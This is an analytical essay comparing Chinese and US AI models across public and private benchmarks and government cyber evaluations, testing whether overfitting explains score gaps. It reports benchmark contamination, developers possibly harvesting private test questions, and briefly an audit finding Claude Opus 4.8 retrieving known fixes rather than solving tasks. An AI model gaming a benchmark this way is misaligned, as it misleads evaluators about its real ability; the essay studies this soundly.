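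A model's developer predicts its drop on new tasks better than its country of origin does. Among Chinese companies, MiniMax shows the most consistent signs of overfitting. AI Stats, which collects published results, puts MiniMax M2.7 at 56.2% on SWE-bench Pro, 5.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 and level with GPT-5.2. On SWE-rebench, M2.7 is 6.6 points behind Kimi and 12.5 behind GPT-5.2. MiniMax M2.5 also had the largest drop of the ten models compared on the January tasks. DeepSeek V3.2, by contrast, lost less on SWE-rebench than any US model in the table.

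Newer models vary as much. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, run each model three times on 21 tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails. In the August results published by Ruby on Rails (2026), Kimi K3 solved 90%, the same as Claude Fable 5 and one run fewer than Claude Opus 5. GLM 5.3 solved 79%. Kimi K3 scored about 3 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified and GLM 5.3 about 16 points lower, while two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, scored 12 and 20 points lower. With only 21 tasks, a model's score can easily be off by 6 points or more, so we can't use these drops to rank the companies. Still, Kimi K3's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that its coding scores come mostly from overfitting.

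## Private test sets run by independent organisations

DeepSWE stopped being a fresh test for newer models once its tasks were online. Some organisations avoid this problem by keeping their test items private and running each new model themselves. Chinese models do worse than the leading US models on most of these tests, often much worse. This gap alone isn't evidence of overfitting, because measuring a drop requires a public version of equal difficulty, and few private tests have one.

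### Who sees the questions

When a closed model is tested on a private set, its developer doesn't receive the correct answers but could store the questions, have experts or a stronger model solve them, and train its next model on the solutions. Binkg suspects MiniMax of doing something like this with AA-Omniscience. This would only help later models, so a company's first result on a new private set is the most trustworthy.

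Testers can prevent an open model's developer from seeing their questions by running the model on another company's servers. METR, a US non-profit that tracks the length of tasks AI agents can handle, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its private tasks require a host that keeps no data and runs the model stably and correctly. Such a host may be hard to find. This problem mostly affects Chinese models, since they are the ones with open weights.

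The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tests an open model through an outside host only when the model's developer doesn't offer its own service. ARC Prize requires every provider to agree not to retain data, but acknowledges that its semi-private questions could still leak over time. It also keeps a fully private set for a public competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this set as theoretically free from leakage, but competition entries have to run on limited computing power, which rules out the largest models.

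US companies have had more chances to benefit from any leak, because ARC Prize has tested more of their models. Of ARC Prize's 38 listed entries from June to November 2026, eight are Chinese. This may be partly because ARC Prize normally tests commercial services only if they earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push a company to build models that work outside benchmarks.

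### ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid without running code or searching the web. In ARC Prize's trials, each puzzle was solved by at least two ordinary people, although eWeek reports that the human panel averaged 60%. The benchmark has 1,000 public training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and 120 puzzles in a semi-private set.

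The table shows when a US model first reached each Chinese model's score on the semi-private set. The Chinese scores from July 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The earlier Chinese scores, and the US scores and dates, come from AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*, a third-party list with some obvious errors, such as a score of 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table excludes those errors and the list's scores inferred from other versions of a model. Dots3-Note appears to belong to the same family as Xiaohongshu's olympiad model.

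| Chinese model | Date | Score | First US model to reach it | Months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 4.0% | o3 preview (4%), Dec 2024 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 11.8% | Grok 4 (16.2%), Jul 2025 | 7 |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 4.9% | Claude Opus 4 (8.6%), May 2025 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 60.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 (69.2%), Feb 2026 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Jul 2026 | 61.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 (69.2%), Feb 2026 | 6 |
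| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Aug 2026 | 61.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 (69.2%), Feb 2026 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aug 2026 | 42.4% | Gemini 3 Pro (45.1%), Nov 2025 | 9 |
| Dots3-Note Preview | Aug 2026 | 76.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (77.1%), Feb 2026 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Aug 2026 | 65.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 (69.2%), Feb 2026 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sep 2026 | 72.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (77.1%), Feb 2026 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Oct 2026 | 78.1% | GPT-5.5 (85%), Apr 2026 | 6 |

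Most of the Chinese models are five to seven months behind on ARC-AGI-2. This is close to the seven-month average lag on Epoch AI's capability index, so the ARC-AGI-2 results give little reason to think that the published average is far too short. The lags could be somewhat longer than the table shows, because AI Stats may leave out the most expensive settings of some US models.

The gap looks much worse in points. The best version of GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% a week before Kimi K3 scored 60.4%. On the 35 benchmarks whose results Moonshot published, by contrast, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Both results can be true because US scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose so fast. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest verified score of any commercial model, at 37.6%. Gemini 3 Pro's higher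 score in the table comes from its Deep Think mode with tools, and AI Stats marks it as self-reported.

Chinese scores then rose just as fast. Z.ai went from 4.9% to 65.8% in about six months, and DeepSeek from 4.0% to 61.4% in eight months. OpenAI had gone from 9.9% with GPT-5 to 52.9% with GPT-5.2 in four months. Developers in both countries probably started to train on this kind of puzzle, although general progress alone could have produced these jumps. Updates to a single model also made a difference. The April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% in CAISI's run, about 15 points less than the August version scored in ARC Prize's run.

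OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead on ARC-AGI-2, but several other US companies trail the best Chinese ones. xAI's Grok 4.5 came out on the same day as Kimi K3 and scored 52.6%, nearly 8 points below it. In mid-October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and Beam 1.0, from the US start-up Reflection, scored 23.5%, while DeepSeek's latest model scored 78.1%.

Closed Chinese models may also be closer to the frontier than the table suggests. ByteDance reported 37.5% for its Seed 2.0 Pro in February 2026, the same week GLM-5 came out. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached that level less than three months earlier. But ARC Prize may not have verified ByteDance's score.

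### Chinese scores on the public puzzles

If Chinese models were overfitted to the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, they should score higher on those than on the semi-private ones. The two sets are similar enough in difficulty that ARC Prize rejects a submitted system's score if its results on them differ by more than 3 points.

ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) shows that the model solved 68 of 120 public puzzles (57%) at maximum effort, compared with 60.4% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) shows that the model solved 72 of the public puzzles (60%), compared with 61.4% on the semi-private set. Both models scored higher on the semi-private set, so their drops are negative, at about −4 and −1 points.

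These figures are approximate. The semi-private scores don't correspond to a whole number of puzzles, so ARC Prize seems to give partial credit when a puzzle has more than one grid to complete. If its list of solved puzzles leaves out partly solved ones, the true public scores could be a few points higher. Sampling error is larger, at about 6 points for each drop.

Even so, K3's results are not what memorisation should produce. K3 failed 52 public puzzles, whose answers anyone can download. A model that has memorised an answer should need little reasoning to give it, but at its lowest reasoning setting K3 solved only 18 public puzzles (15%), compared with 12.4% on the semi-private set.

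Calculating an extra drop would require the same counts for US models. But the Chinese drops are at or below zero, so the extra drop could be positive only if US models did noticeably better on the semi-private set than on the public one, which is unlikely if the sets are equally hard. GPT-5.6 probably scored around 90% on the public set too, which would put K3 more than 30 points behind on both. The gap on ARC-AGI-2 therefore seems to reflect an ability that the usual coding and mathematics benchmarks don't measure well.

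Results on the older ARC-AGI-1 are harder to interpret. K3 solved about 95% of the public puzzles and 94.5% of the semi-private ones, while V4 Flash solved about 95% of the public puzzles and 89.0% of the semi-private ones. V4 Flash's drop of about 6 points is within the range ARC Prize expects, which is up to 10 points because the public set is easier. However, when ARC Prize first noticed the difference between the two sets, its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* listed contamination as one possible cause, along with small samples and poorly matched difficulty.

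Similar scores on the two sets could also mean that both have leaked, and ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a warning sign. But this seems unlikely here, because the models fail about 40% of each set.

The comparison can't detect benchmark-targeted training, because training on similar puzzles raises both scores. Training on synthetic puzzles helped the winning model in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, which had only 4 billion parameters, score 24% on the fully private set at a time when GPT-5 scored 9.9% on the semi-private one. US companies have also trained models on similar puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI trained a preview of o3 on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 before it scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. Those puzzles are meant for training, so this wasn't cheating, but a high score partly reflects preparation.

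MiniMax would be the most interesting company to check, given its large drops on software tasks, but ARC Prize's results from June to November 2026 don't include any MiniMax models.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games. An agent has to explore each game to find out how it works and "adapt on the fly to novel interactive environments" (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*).

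In spring 2026 no model could do the ARC-AGI-3 tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the semi-private set of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September.

DeepSeek is the only Chinese company with a score in ARC Prize's results. V4.1 Flash scored 3.26% on 10 September, two months after GPT-5.6 passed that level. The October version scored 5.81%, a little over three months after GPT-5.6 passed that level. The lag in months is shorter than on ARC-AGI-2, although DeepSeek trails the best US model by more than 90 points. US scores rose from near zero to near 100% within two months, so the lag mostly depends on when the Chinese model came out. The formula that converts points into months assumes a steady rise, so it doesn't work here.

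The harness further complicates the comparison. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep notes during a game. A second harness uses features designed by the model's developer, which can preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compress long histories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the second. Its summary table mixes results from both. A better harness might also help DeepSeek, but the improvement would have to be enormous to close the gap.

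Overfitting is a poor explanation for such low scores, because DeepSeek had no high score on a public version of these games. Some US models did no better, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%. By late 2026, only the strongest models seemed able to learn an unfamiliar game.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems written by expert mathematicians. Our World in Data counts 300 in the first three tiers of difficulty and 50 in Tier 4, the hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that a Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks. Only two of the 50 were public, so Epoch AI tested models on the other 48.

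The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 scored about 39% on Tier 4 of Epoch AI's mathematics test, far behind the best US models. It also reports that K3 ranked first on Code Arena's web design benchmark, where people vote for the result they prefer. Mathematical research and web design have little in common, so K3 could do well at web design and poorly at mathematics without any overfitting.

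K3 is nevertheless well ahead of the US models of 2025. GPT-5 Pro, released in August 2025, set a record of 13% when Epoch AI tested it, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved one problem fewer. The first US model to reach 39% must have come out after GPT-5 Pro, so K3's lag on these problems is less than eleven months. This is only a rough upper limit, because Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June 2026, after GPT-5 Pro's result and before K3's.

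The problems are also better hidden from some companies than from others. OpenAI funded much of FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI has withheld some. OpenAI agreed not to train on the material it has, but outsiders can't check this. Epoch AI also had to enter problems by hand into the companies' web apps when it tested GPT-5 Pro and two rival models, because none of them was available through an API, the usual way to run a model from other software.

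If OpenAI's models benefited from this access, FrontierMath would exaggerate how far Chinese models are behind. Comparing K3 with Google's and Anthropic's models would avoid most of the problem, since neither company has the same access. Better still, Epoch AI could compare OpenAI's scores on the problems OpenAI has with its scores on the problems it doesn't have. If the two sets are equally hard, the difference would be how much OpenAI's scores drop on held-out problems.

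Any drop for K3 is harder to calculate because Tier 4 has no close public counterpart. Contest exams such as the AIME cover shorter and more familiar problems.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. It pays skilled people to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that can be written as

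p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where p is the agent's probability of success, t is the time a person needs, β (beta) is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. An agent with a horizon of one hour should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. This is much like the IRT formula, with the length of a task in place of its difficulty.

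Four results allow a comparison with older US models:

| Chinese model | Released | Roughly level with | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jun 2024 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | o1-preview, Sep 2024 | 4 |
| DeepSeek models of mid-2025 | Mid-2025 | Frontier models of late 2024 | About 6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | 8 |

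The R1 result comes from METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), which found R1 slightly better than o1-preview on general tasks. METR ran R1 on another company's servers. The V3 and mid-2025 results come from PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary of METR's findings, so it is a weak source. According to the summary, METR also tested several Qwen models, and R1 did no better than GPT-4o on AI research tasks.

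Kimi K2 Thinking had a horizon of 58 minutes when run through the hosting company Novita AI. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes METR's newer and larger set of tasks, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes. The eight-month gap is only approximate because the two figures come from different versions of the test. METR's list of updates, which runs to May 2026, shows no Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking, so there is no result for Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.

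OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, did no better, with a horizon of 45 minutes. GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The gap between OpenAI's own open and closed models was therefore larger than the gap between GPT-5 and K2 Thinking. Differences in size and training budget are a more natural explanation for such gaps than nationality.

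K2 Thinking was also 10 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a US model from about the same time, on SWE-bench Verified. So the public benchmark showed at least part of the weakness found on METR's tasks, although METR's tasks may have shown more clearly how large it was.

louismegatron, in *louismegatron's Shortform*, suggests that the gap is partly one of reliability. If a model solves a task with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in n independent attempts is

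1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Two runs of a Chinese model may still cost less than one run of a US model. A second attempt would raise a 50% chance of success to 75% only if attempts at the same task were independent, and they aren't. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Retrying can't help with tasks that a model always fails, and the user also has to recognise which attempt worked.

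Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent a developer from training a model in the skills those tasks test. *How to game the METR plot* says that most of the longer tasks involve security puzzles or training machine learning models, which US companies already emphasise. It argues that Moonshot or DeepSeek could sharply raise their models' time horizons by training on similar tasks. Since only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most at the time, one or two extra successes would change the result noticeably. If this is right, part of the gap METR measured between US and Chinese models comes from US companies training on tasks like METR's, even if they do so for commercial reasons.

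### Logic puzzles and tax returns

Two smaller tests cover skills that developers have had less reason to train for. Pencil Puzzle Bench uses 300 Sudoku-style logic puzzles of 20 kinds, drawn from a collection of more than 62,000. Software checks every step. Approximate Labs, which made the test, reports that the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each solve more than 33% of the puzzles, while the best Chinese open-weight model solves 6%. The test is obscure but not private, because Approximate Labs released the collection as a software package.

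As with DeepSWE's long tasks, small differences in reliability could produce most of this gap. If puzzles take 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 97.8% of the time would solve 33% of them, and one that does so 94.5% of the time would solve 6%. Scores also depend on how the test is run. Letting models check their moves as they went added about 5 points for a model with extended reasoning and 30 points for one without.

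Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests tax work, and counts an attempt as successful only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 10.8%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 4.8% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 3.2%. The Chinese models' scores were 1.6% for Hy4 Preview, 1.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.4% for GLM 5.3, and zero for Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

This fits the prediction in *Interconnects* that open models would do poorly in fields such as accounting, and it is better evidence of narrow skills than of overfitting. With scores this low, the strict pass mark may also hide how close the failed attempts came. Surge AI sells training data to AI companies, so even if the test items are new to every model, some developers may have bought more training data for this kind of work than others.

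## Evaluations by the US and UK governments

Two government bodies run their own tests of Chinese models. CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. Of the available results, this one most directly suggests that the published lag is too short. Since 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The two bodies have used a few unpublished tests, but most of the gaps they report come at least partly from public ones.

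### DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks in 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the benchmarks were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best US model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks.

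In December 2025, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking on eight tests, alongside the earlier models' scores. CVE-Bench and Cybench measure hacking ability, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU are broad knowledge exams, and the tests in the last two rows are mathematics contests.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 65.6% | 66.7% | 42.2% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
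| Cybench | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% | 56.2% | 54.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8% | 90.2% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| MMMLU | 87.7% | 83.8% | 77.7% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| GPQA | 86.9% | 78.8% | 71.2% | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 82.2% | 82.3% | 93.1% | 86.2% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 66.7% | 72.9% | 84.3% | 77.6% |

Kimi K2 Thinking is within 5 points of GPT-5 on the three knowledge and science tests, and slightly ahead on one of the mathematics contests. It is 7 points behind on SWE-bench Verified, 15 on CVE-Bench and 34 on Cybench. These tests are public (CAISI's later documentation lists both mathematics contests as public too), so Moonshot could have trained on most of them. A Chinese model can therefore do well on exam questions and badly at hacking without being overfitted, and it would probably show the same weakness on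 an unpublished test of similar skills.

Claude Opus 4, released about six months before Kimi K2 Thinking, has almost the opposite strengths. It trails Kimi by 18 points on OTIS-AIME but leads by 10 on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on CVE-Bench. Whether Kimi appears more or less than six months behind therefore depends on the benchmark.

DeepSeek V3.1 beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost to it on both hacking tests, so DeepSeek's weakness at the time seems to have been in cybersecurity more than in agent tasks generally.

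### The scores behind the eight-month lag

CAISI evaluated V4 Pro on nine tests in five domains. Two were unpublished: the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, which CAISI built itself. In PortBench, an agent gets a working command-line program in one programming language and must rewrite it in another. CAISI runs hidden test cases on the new version and reports the percentage that pass, so an incomplete program can earn a partial score.

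The cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, also came from CAISI, but it is public. It has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges from a training platform run by Arizona State University. In each challenge, the solver has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

CAISI gave the five domains equal weight in the IRT score and divided each domain's weight equally among its tests, which gives the weights in the table.

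| Test | Domain | Unpublished | Weight | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4 Pro's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | No | 20% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | −14 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | No | 10% | 79% | 74% | −5 points |
| PortBench | Software | Yes | 10% | 60% | 44% | −16 points |
| FrontierScience | Science | No | 10% | 72% | 74% | 2 points |
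| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 10% | 91% | 90% | −1 point |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 20% | 63% | 46% | −17 points |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | No | 6.7% | 92% | 97% | 5 points |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 6.7% | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 6.7% | 94% | 96% | 2 points |

V4 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by an average of less than a point on the six public tests of science, mathematics and coding, but trails it by 17 and 16 points on the two unpublished tests. Overfitting would produce this pattern. However, V4 Pro also trails by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so secrecy alone can't explain why it does worse on some tests than others.

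The weights make it possible to work out how much each test contributes to the gap. In the usual way of fitting this kind of IRT model, a model's ability θ settles at the value where its expected score equals its actual score:

Σ wⱼ σ(θ − δⱼ) = Σ wⱼ yⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of task j, δⱼ is its difficulty, and yⱼ is 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it didn't. For two models that took the same tests, the one with the higher weighted average score therefore gets the higher ability. The weighted averages are 70.7% for Opus 4.6 and 63.1% for V4 Pro, a gap of 7.7 points. ARC-AGI-2 contributes 3.4 of those points, CTF-Archive-Diamond 2.8 and PortBench 1.6. The other six tests almost cancel out.

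In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a post from the *Interconnects* newsletter, Brand and Lambert (2026) also attribute the large difference in CAISI's overall scores to these three tests. Florian Brand wrote most of that passage. About two thirds of the gap comes from the unpublished tests and one third from the public cyber test.

The overall scores are 999 for Opus 4.6 and 800 for V4 Pro, which on CAISI's scale means Opus has about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. No single test in the table shows an odds ratio that large in Opus's favour. The ratios are about 2.0 on ARC-AGI-2, 1.9 on PortBench and 1.8 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The overall figure could still be right, because when a test mixes very easy and very hard tasks, both models pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones, so their average scores differ less than their odds on any one task. Still, a 16-point gap on PortBench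 is easier to interpret than a 199-point gap in ability.

### PortBench and a US model of similar ability

GPT-5.4 mini is a better comparison than Opus 4.6 for detecting overfitting in V4 Pro. CAISI estimates that Opus 4.6 is stronger than V4 Pro, but it describes GPT-5.4 mini, which has an overall score of 749, as similar. The next table gives scores for V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and on PortBench, which isn't. It also includes scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers three more models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

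| Model | Country | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Fall | Odds fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75.3% | 41.7% | 34 points | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73% | 41% | 32 points | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 73.6% | 43.8% | 30 points | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26 points | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 79% | 60% | 19 points | 2.5 |
| Mythos Preview | US | 89.6% | 80.1% | 10 points | 2.1 |
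| GPT-5.5 | US | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3 points | 1.2 |

The two Chinese models fell by an average of 32 points and the five US models by an average of 18. However, GPT-5.4 mini, the US model closest to the Chinese models in ability, also fell by 32 points. Measured in odds, even Opus 4.8 fell about as far as GLM-5.2.

The comparison could miss a moderate difference between Chinese and US models. PortBench scores have standard errors of about 5 points for these models, so the difference between V4 Pro's fall and GPT-5.4 mini's has a standard error of around 8. The comparison also relies on only one small US model. The table does show that a US model can also fall 30 points from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench.

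The falls from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench aren't drops in the strict sense either, because nobody matched the two tests in difficulty. The models' odds of success fell by factors ranging from 1.2 to 4.4. If PortBench were only harder, those factors would be about the same, so it must also depend on some ability that SWE-bench Verified measures poorly. Porting a whole program probably takes longer than fixing one bug and leaves more room for small errors. Models with similar SWE-bench Verified scores also have large gaps between them on DeepSWE, which supports this explanation.

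Opus 4.8 scores 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but less than 1 point higher on PortBench, which is perhaps the oddest result in the table. A Chinese company with that pair of results would probably be accused of benchmaxxing. There is some reason for suspicion here too, because Cursor's audit found Opus 4.8 retrieving known fixes on a different software benchmark, while Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing that way. But the PortBench difference has a standard error of perhaps 6 points, so Opus 4.8 could actually be several points better at porting.

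The check can't be repeated on ARC-AGI-2 because technical problems spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run. However, Kimi K3 and a smaller DeepSeek V4 model did no worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones. V4 Pro's 17-point gap behind Opus 4.6 is therefore more likely to reflect weaker abstract reasoning than memorisation of the public puzzles.

### Level with GPT-5?

CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, which isn't in the V4 Pro score table, but GPT-5's scores from the 2025 evaluations make the match look surprising. CAISI reported that GPT-5 scored 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 86.9% on GPQA, 91.8% on SMT 2025 and 91.9% on OTIS-AIME 2025. V4 Pro scored higher on all four, with 74%, 90%, 96% and 97%. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored 9.9% in ARC Prize's run, while V4 Pro scored 46%.

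V4 Pro beats GPT-5 on all five, including one of the two unpublished tests. If those scores still stand, GPT-5 is level overall only because it does better on the remaining tests, such as PortBench and the cybersecurity tests. CAISI may have rerun GPT-5 with a larger token budget and got higher scores. If it didn't, the eight-month lag depends heavily on cybersecurity and porting, even though the headline describes general capability.

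Missing results could also affect the estimates. IRT can place two models on the same scale even if they were run on partly different tests, as long as enough tests and models overlap. This works when a single ability explains every result. If CAISI never ran GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro's middling score on that test would count against it, but GPT-5's much worse score would be left out. The published margin of error for V4 Pro's ability, 28 points either way, doesn't include this uncertainty.

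CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 two months later gives a sense of how much the choice of tests matters. It found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. PortBench was the only unpublished capability test this time, and the 15 benchmarks behind the overall score don't include ARC-AGI-2.

GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have nearly the same scores on the eight tests they share. With the four domains weighted equally, GLM-5.2 averages 69.5% and V4 Pro 67.3%. Most of that difference comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro's score is partly an estimate, and V4 Pro is 2 points ahead on PortBench. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which is four months newer. If it had matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5 too, GLM-5.2's lag would have been ten months instead of six.

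Some of the change may be real, because GLM-5.2 was also tested on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark that wasn't used for V4 Pro. But the lag can move by four months when the scores barely change, so it isn't precise enough to measure an overfitting effect of two or three months.

Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 higher than CAISI's results do, placing it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI objects that GLM-5.2 is well behind even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test on which GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Results on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, also give reason to doubt Z.ai's claim. In CAISI's run of that test, GLM-5.2 scored 12 points below Opus 4.8 and about 4 below Opus 4.6. A developer's results can differ from an independent evaluator's because of who runs the tests and which tests they choose, without any overfitting.

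### Cyber evaluations

The two governments have tested models most on cybersecurity, because both institutes want to know when anyone will be able to download a dangerous model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro lag by four to seven months. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

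The estimate combines two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

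The second kind is a simulated attack on a computer network. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that wasn't at the cyber frontier even then. V4 Pro is therefore more than seven months behind on this test, which is outside the headline range.

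V4 Pro again does better on short tasks than on long ones. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It notes that a model may stop because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it can't sustain a long plan. It also thinks its results slightly underestimate the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It found the model's cyber ability to be on par with that of Opus 4.6, which is also a lag of four months. The agreement is reassuring, but neither institute compared a public cyber test with an unseen one of equal difficulty, so neither result measures overfitting.

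UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a much wider gap. One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers built from 41 real security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The most powerful attacks achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved this in the 41 tasks, while the most capable US models did so in 20 on average.

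K3 also reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest US models had finished it six or seven times out of ten. K3 therefore seems to have most of the necessary skills but to use them unreliably.

These gaps are too large for chance to explain. With no successes in 41 tasks, K3's true rate of code execution on similar tasks is probably below about 7%. But ExploitBench is public, so Moonshot could have trained on it, and a poor score on a public test can't be a sign of overfitting to that test. The result is evidence of a real gap in hacking ability, but unless someone cares about hacking in particular, it doesn't support the claim that general benchmarks understate China's lag.

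The wide gap could also reflect a lag of a few months. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In its assessment of GLM-5.2 shortly before, CAISI measured 40.7% for GPT-5.5, released about three months before K3, and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one set of runs and 24.4% in the other, so the two sets aren't perfectly comparable. Still, K3 appears to be 6 to 9 points behind those two models and 44 behind the newest ones. As on ARC-AGI-2, US scores rose so fast that a short lag could mean a large gap in points.

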